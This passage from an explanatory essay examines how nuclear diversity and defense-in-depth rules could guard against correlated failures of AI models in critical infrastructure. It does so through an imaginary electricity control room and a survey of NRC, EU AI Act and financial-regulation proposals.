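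The tests at the limits of the permitted inputs come closer to rare conditions. The average overlap score rose from 2.04 on ordinary tests to 3.39 on these edge cases, which suggests that failures overlap more on unusual inputs. Part of the rise may come from the number of tests, because the same degree of overlap gives a higher score when there are more tests, and each problem had about 21 edge cases but only 10 ordinary tests.

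Real systems also surround a model with instructions, memory, software tools and other models. Tieman and Markou tested models without these additions, which they expect could increase or reduce the differences between models. Two different models that read the same faulty database may fail together even if they never made the same error on a benchmark. In service, an unusual condition can also last for hours and affect every repeated attempt. Nobody has an answer key to show that the models have agreed on a mistake.

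## What the nuclear rules suggest for AI-dependent critical systems

Under the nuclear procedure, the analyst assumes a shared failure and asks what still works, so applying it to AI models does not require an estimate of how often they fail together. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) has already discussed the nuclear industry's layers of defense as a model for advanced AI. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) cited the NRC's study of diversity strategies in its advice on self-driving vehicles. Neither paper applied a D3 assessment to an electricity control room, so the case that follows is an inference from the nuclear rules and not a regulator's proposal.

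### One model in an electricity control room

Grid operators are already interested in such tools. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the organization that runs most of the Texas grid, describes machine-learning systems that could give operators real-time recommendations. The control room in this example is imaginary and relies on AI more heavily than the paper describes.

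It serves a city that uses 2,600 megawatts (MW) at peak. Local plants supply part of this, and three identical power lines bring in the rest from a region with cheaper electricity. Each line can carry 600 MW continuously. Operators plan for the sudden loss of any one line, so they limit imports to the 1,200 MW that the other two can carry. When imports would exceed this limit, the operators redispatch, telling local plants to produce more and distant plants to produce less.

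| Function | What performs it |
|---|---|
| Forecast demand and wind power | AI model |
| Propose a redispatch every five minutes | The same model |
| Check each proposal against the line limits | A second copy of the model, with different instructions |
| Summarize alarms for the operators | The same model |
| Measure line flows and disconnect overheating lines | Conventional meters and relays |
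| Order plants to change output by telephone | Operators |

An analyst following the nuclear method would put the first four functions in one block because they use the same model. Their prompts differ, but the NRC staff treat identical software as a source of shared failure, and so far there is no evidence that a different prompt removes much of the overlap in failures. The analyst would also mark the grid data as a shared dependency, because all four functions read it.

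Next, the analyst assumes that the block fails in the most harmful credible way. The model underestimates demand and proposes 1,500 MW of imports. Its copy approves the proposal, and the alarm summary shows nothing unusual. The watchdog timers don't run out because none of the computers crash.

Lightning then disconnects one line. The other two now carry 750 MW each, 25% more than their rating. Suppose they can do so for 20 minutes before they overheat and the relays disconnect one. The last line would then have to carry all 1,500 MW and would also disconnect, and the city would lose more than half its supply.

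A similar failure has happened in a grid control room without any AI. On August 14, 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working before a blackout across parts of the United States and Canada. According to The Register (2004), two processes had gained write access to the same data at once, corrupting it and sending the alarm program into an endless loop.

The utility's backup server ran the same software. eWeek's *Blackouts Begin at Home* quotes the official investigation, which found that the alarm program moved to the backup "while still stalled". The backup failed 13 minutes later. *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, an investigation report, adds that the utility had no way of detecting an alarm failure, so its computer support staff did not know about the problem for 40 minutes. Operators in the imaginary control room have half that time to save the lines.

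### Comparing four remedies

The city's grid operator could respond to the assessment in four ways:

- It could replace the checking copy with a second vendor's model.
- It could add a rule-based limiter, a short program without AI that rejects any proposal above the import limit and substitutes a redispatch that engineers worked out in advance.
- It could give trained operators displays that take readings directly from the line meters, without passing through the model or the grid database.
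- It could tolerate the failure by automatically disconnecting 300 MW of customers, about one in nine, if a line overloads.

The table shows how each remedy would cope with four events if every use of the original model had failed.

| Event | Second vendor's model | Rule-based limiter | Operators with independent displays | Disconnecting 300 MW of customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A line fails while the model allows 1,500 MW of imports | Helps only if it had rejected the proposal | Prevents the overload by holding imports to 1,200 MW | Can redispatch by hand if they are quick enough | Brings the other two lines back to their rating |
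| Wind power falls 300 MW short of the forecast, and imports rise from 1,200 to 1,500 MW | Helps only if its own forecast is better | Orders more local power once imports pass 1,200 MW | Can see the rise and respond | Protects the lines if one then fails |
| The grid data show a line in service that is out for maintenance | Reads the same wrong data | Allows 1,200 MW when the true limit is 600 MW | Can respond if they know about the maintenance | Leaves the last line at 150% of its rating if the other fails |
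| The model needlessly tells a 300 MW local plant to shut down | May reject the order | Rejects it if imports would pass 1,200 MW | Can cancel the order | Protects the lines if one then fails |

The limiter is the strongest remedy for overloads its engineers foresaw but the weakest for errors in the data or in the limit itself. Its designers could reduce this weakness by giving it separate measurements of which lines are in service. Nuclear engineers value signal diversity for the same reason.

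A second vendor's model might catch errors that nobody wrote a rule for, such as an implausible forecast, but the size of the benefit is hard to predict. At one proposal every five minutes, the original model makes about 105,000 proposals a year. If 1 in 1,000 is unsafe, that is 105 unsafe proposals. If the second model is equally accurate and its errors are independent, it would approve one of them about every ten years. If the correlation between the two models' errors were 0.38, the average Chen found on a difficult test, it would approve about 40 every year. Neither figure is a forecast, because test questions may not represent dispatch decisions, but the gap shows how much the benefit depends on the correlation between the models' errors, which cannot be determined just from knowing that they come from different vendors.

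Operators can cope with the line failure if they need less than the 20 minutes available. Suppose they take 2 minutes to notice the overload and 4 to decide what to do, and local plants need 10 minutes to produce another 300 MW. That totals 16 minutes, which leaves a margin of only 4. Without independent displays, the operators would rely on an alarm summary that shows no problem.

Asking the same operators to check every proposal would work less well. Checking 288 proposals a day at 2 minutes each would take 9.6 hours, and almost all of them would be correct. The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators warn in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) that people may stop monitoring a system that usually works and so stop being an effective backup.

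Tolerating the failure has no drawback until a line fails, when some customers lose power so that the rest can keep it. The NRC can judge a plant's response against radiation limits, but a grid regulator would first have to decide how many customers may lose power, for how long and how often. Hospitals and water pumps would need to be on circuits that the system never disconnects.

A sensible design would probably combine the limiter with independent displays and keep automatic disconnection as a last resort. A second model could then improve everyday decisions without being the city's main protection. The NRC staff accept that one solution may not suit every digital system, and they have approved designs that use different solutions in different parts.

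### Lessons that carry over, and their limits

A rule should specify the function that must survive, not how many vendors an operator must use. In the imaginary control room, that function is keeping the lines within their limits after one line fails. An operator may lose it despite buying models from two companies, or keep it with one model and a sound limiter. Tieman and Markou argue that counting providers and model families can overstate diversity. They want auditors to measure how similarly the models behave and check whether those measurements predict joint failures.

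Functions are harder to list when one general-purpose model does many jobs. Staff might start using the alarm summarizer to draft switching instructions, a use nobody assessed. A rule based on functions therefore needs a way to detect new uses, such as having operators approve each one before staff rely on it.

The strictness of the rules should depend on the consequences of a failure. The three nuclear regulators sort AI systems into four regions by how significant a failure would be and how autonomously the system acts. If a failure matters greatly but people can check the output before acting on it, the regulators want a robust check. If people have no time to check, the AI has to work properly or more robust equipment has to limit the damage. The imaginary redispatch model would move from the first of these regions to the second if the grid operator let it send orders directly to power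 plants.

The category can be misleading when harm is indirect. The regulators give the example of an AI system that recommends less maintenance on a plant's turbine. The turbine might then trip more often, which would trip the reactor more often and put more demands on its safety systems. Similarly, the alarm summarizer controls nothing, but operators who trust it may fail to act, so the grid operator should grade it together with the functions that depend on it.

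An operator that relies on a second model should document why the two are unlikely to fail together. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues list differences that developers can introduce deliberately, including different training data, model architectures and development tools, and separate teams for development and testing. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) suggests combining a neural network with a decision tree or rule-based system and having a separate program compare their outputs. A list of differences describes only how the models were made, so the operator would also need to test how often both fail on the same realistic cases.

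Those tests can become outdated when a vendor updates a model. Bloomfield and colleagues trained a neural network to distinguish normal network traffic from attacks, then retrained it with additional data. Accuracy on 170,603 test sessions rose from 97.7% to 99%, but the retrained network misclassified 784 sessions that the original had classified correctly. If 99% means about 1,700 errors, nearly half of them were new. If the new errors fall on inputs that a backup also tends to get wrong, the pair could become less safe even though neither part got worse. The operator should repeat the joint tests after each update and keep the old version until the new one passes.

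A backup can be simpler than the system it protects. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby propose guarding AI with a hierarchy of less complex systems, including conventional components that engineers can verify thoroughly. They propose this because they consider near-complete understanding of a critical component's behavior infeasible for AI. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they argue that engineers should focus on using AI safely within a system rather than on making the AI itself safe.

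This works in the control room because a meter can measure the flow on a power line and a short program can compare it with a limit. It is much harder for a self-driving car, where a guard must recognize a pedestrian before it can decide whether the car is too close. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that some guards need AI to perceive their surroundings. A hospital AI assistant that writes advice in ordinary language is even harder to check, because there is no simple rule for deciding whether the advice is right.

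An assessment should count false actions as well as missed ones. If the second vendor's model wrongly rejects 1 safe proposal in 200, staff will have about ten false rejections a week, which they could handle by hand. If it wrongly rejects 1 in 20, they will have about 14 a day, and operators may learn to override the model even when it is right.

Bloomfield and colleagues saw false braking in an experimental self-driving golf cart, which sometimes judged a stationary object at a safe distance to be too close. After each false braking command, the cart had to stop completely before it could accelerate again. They proposed braking only after several consecutive signals, which would prevent some false stops but slightly delay the real ones. The designers could not settle disagreements by majority vote because there were only two channels, so they trusted the laser sensor more and used the camera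 as a check.

### Where the analogy breaks down

Ee and colleagues concluded that nuclear safety offers AI developers useful principles but is not a good model to copy directly. They preferred cybersecurity, partly because its systems and threats change quickly, as they do in AI. Four of the differences they describe between nuclear power and AI matter for rules on diversity, though how much each matters depends on how the AI is used.

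Reactors have a safe state, so designers know in advance which actions the backup should take. A power grid must keep supply and demand in balance at every moment, and shutting it down is the accident that operators are trying to prevent. The limiter cannot just reject a proposal and leave the plants as they were, because rising demand may have made the existing arrangement unsafe, so it needs a tested alternative for each situation. Some AI uses are more like a reactor. For example, a model that screens bank payments can hold a doubtful payment for a person to review, although a long delay may also do harm.

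Reactor engineers also work from a fixed list of 20 or 30 events. Grid operators can make a comparable list of lines and generators that might fail, though the list for a large grid has many more entries and combinations. This makes a grid control room a better match for the nuclear method than most uses of AI. Developers of a general-purpose model cannot list all the requests it will receive, so they cannot check what still works for each one.

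Reactor software changes slowly, and each significant change goes through an engineering evaluation. Ee and colleagues contrast this with AI, where the leading type of system changed completely within a few years. An assessment of two particular models could be out of date before a regulator finished reviewing it. A limiter or an independent display would usually stay in place when the model changed, so assessors could avoid repeating much of their work.

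Adversaries are the most serious difference, because an attacker can look for an input that defeats both models and use it at the worst moment. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) argues that a diverse set of AI models can still share vulnerabilities. Distillation can pass a large model's exploitable defects on to smaller models.

Whether adding a different model makes an attack harder depends on how the system combines the two. If an attacker has to deceive both models to get a dangerous order through, the attack is harder unless both have the same weakness. But if either model can disconnect customers by itself, the attacker has two targets instead of one. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore advise weighing the benefits of diversity against the extra complexity and the larger number of ways into the system. The NRC staff largely treat diversity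 and cybersecurity separately. When they review a protection system's cybersecurity features under BTP 7-19, they check only that the features do not make the system less reliable or less able to do its job.

Ee and colleagues also describe reactors as hardware systems and AI as software, which makes AI failure rates harder to estimate. The three nuclear regulators agree that there is currently no method for quantifying the failure probability of an AI component. This matters less for diversity rules, because a D3 assessment does not depend on that probability.

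### Should regulators require different models?

The best argument for a mandate is that individual buyers have little reason to diversify on their own. Each grid operator gains by choosing the most accurate model, but if they all choose the same one, a single defect could affect them all on the same day. Most of the harm would fall on customers and neighboring grids. The nuclear regulators raise a similar concern about common-cause failure in AI systems that several reactor sites use.

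Economists have proposed rules for this problem in finance. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) recommends diverse training data, guidance on model architecture and a limit on the correlation between models at the most important financial institutions. In its simulations, cutting the correlation from 0.7 to 0.3 reduced the risk multiplier from 1.52 to 1.08. It tentatively suggests a ceiling of 0.5 but calls for further empirical work first. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026) proposes that institutions report a "model diversity ratio" alongside their other risk figures.

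Shared failures can also cancel most of the benefit of adding more AI safeguards, as they do with redundant reactor channels. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example of ten safety techniques that each fail 1 time in 10. If their failures were independent, all ten would fail together 1 time in 10 billion. If 1% of each technique's failures had a common cause, all ten would fail together about 1 time in 1,000. Requiring diversity is meant to reduce that shared 1%, and it can protect against defects that nobody has anticipated.

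The main objection to a mandate is that it would probably require something easy to check, such as a second supplier, which is weak evidence of independence. Measuring actual overlap is harder. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* acknowledges that measuring correlation in real time would require access to firms' proprietary models. It also cites a 2024 warning from the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, that overly prescriptive diversity rules could make firms more alike by narrowing the range of algorithms they may use.

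A mandate could also make individual systems worse. If only a few models are good enough for a control room, the second model may make many more mistakes than the first. It would add costs, false rejections and another connection that an attacker could use. Operators might treat agreement between the two models as proof that both are right and stop looking at the line meters.

Philosophers have questioned whether uniformity is as harmful as critics assume. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that, for algorithms that make decisions in areas such as hiring, lending and criminal justice, a comparison with single-crop farming does not settle the question. It also gives reasons to doubt that using one algorithm increases the risk of the same people being rejected everywhere, and argues that considerations of personal agency support both sides. These doubts apply less to power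 grids, where simultaneous failures add up. If ten grids each lose 300 MW at different times, their neighbors can help, but they may not be able to if all ten lose it at once.

That example also shows that diversity inside one control room differs from diversity across an industry. Suppose a law requires every grid operator to use two models, and ten operators all choose the same two. Each complies, but a defect in either model would be present in all ten control rooms. If five operators used one model and five used another, a single defect would be present in only half of the control rooms, although no operator would have a second model. A regulator worried about simultaneous failures would need to look at the whole market, but a D3 assessment covers one plant at a time.

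The nuclear experience favors a narrower rule over a general mandate. A regulator could require an independent means of performing any function whose loss the public could not tolerate, and let the operator choose that means. A second model could qualify if the operator had evidence about that particular pair of models, as could a limiter, a trained crew or a design that tolerates the loss. The regulator could also collect information on which models operators use, to learn how many control rooms one defect might affect. The NRC's policy moved toward a narrower rule in 2023, when it stopped requiring a diverse means in every case.

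Some evidence supports including people among the choices. In the simulations in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, limiting how far people depend on AI was the most effective single measure, reducing market volatility by 26%. The result comes from a model of financial markets, but grid operators who no longer practice redispatching by hand would also make a poor backup.

### What official texts say now

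No official text discussed here requires an operator to use different AI models. The 2024 paper by the three nuclear regulators is neither a requirement nor guidance, and each country will follow its usual process if it decides to write rules. The regulators expect existing principles such as diversity, redundancy and separation to still apply to AI. The imaginary limiter follows their suggestions to pair AI with the simplest possible technology, so that unknown failures do not cause harm, and to use conventional systems to keep the AI's inputs and outputs within safe limits.

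The regulators recognize that AI may be unsuitable for some applications, either because the consequences of failure are so high that an owner would find it very hard to justify using AI, or because no conventional system could take over quickly enough. They do not expect nuclear-specific AI standards in the near future, so owners would have to start from existing standards and identify the gaps.

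Later NRC statements leave the existing rules in place. *How the NRC is Preparing for SI Technologies in the Nuclear Industry* (2026), a web page that uses "super intelligence" as the term for AI, describes an October 2024 review of the agency's regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. The review found the framework generally sufficient for AI, though some areas might need clearer guidance. The NRC is also working with French and German organizations on using language software to analyze reports of plant events, with experts making the final judgments.

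In September 2026, Caroline Carusone, the NRC's chief AI officer, told a public workshop that the agency needs to understand what an AI system does, what evidence supports it and "how it could fail". The NRC plans to publish a new AI strategy within months, according to FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*. Much of what she described was the agency's own use of AI, such as saving inspectors time on paperwork. For applications that rely on AI, she mentioned building expertise and evaluating where the regulatory approach may need to change, but she announced no new requirement.

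The European Union's binding rules on backups for AI are loosely worded. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Developers may achieve this through "technical redundancy solutions", which may include backup or fail-safe plans, but the article leaves the method to them and does not mention diversity. Because a second copy of the same model is a form of redundancy, a developer might present it as a backup even though it would share every defect. A regulator could object that such a system is not as resilient as possible.

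Article 15 goes further than BTP 7-19 by also requiring resilience against attacks, including corrupted training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Recital 75 of the EU AI Act, which explains the purpose of the rules, describes a fail-safe plan as a mechanism that lets a system safely interrupt its operation when something goes wrong. In a control room, interrupting the AI is safe only if operators or other equipment can take over.

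Developers do not yet have to comply with Article 15. Its duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect a few days earlier and postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The earlier date covers uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, including AI that serves as a safety component in supplying electricity. The later one covers AI in products that already fall under other EU safety laws. The model that checks proposals in the imaginary control room would probably count as a safety component, so the earlier date would apply to it. It is less clear whether the model that makes the proposals would also count, since its main job is to run the grid, not to protect it.
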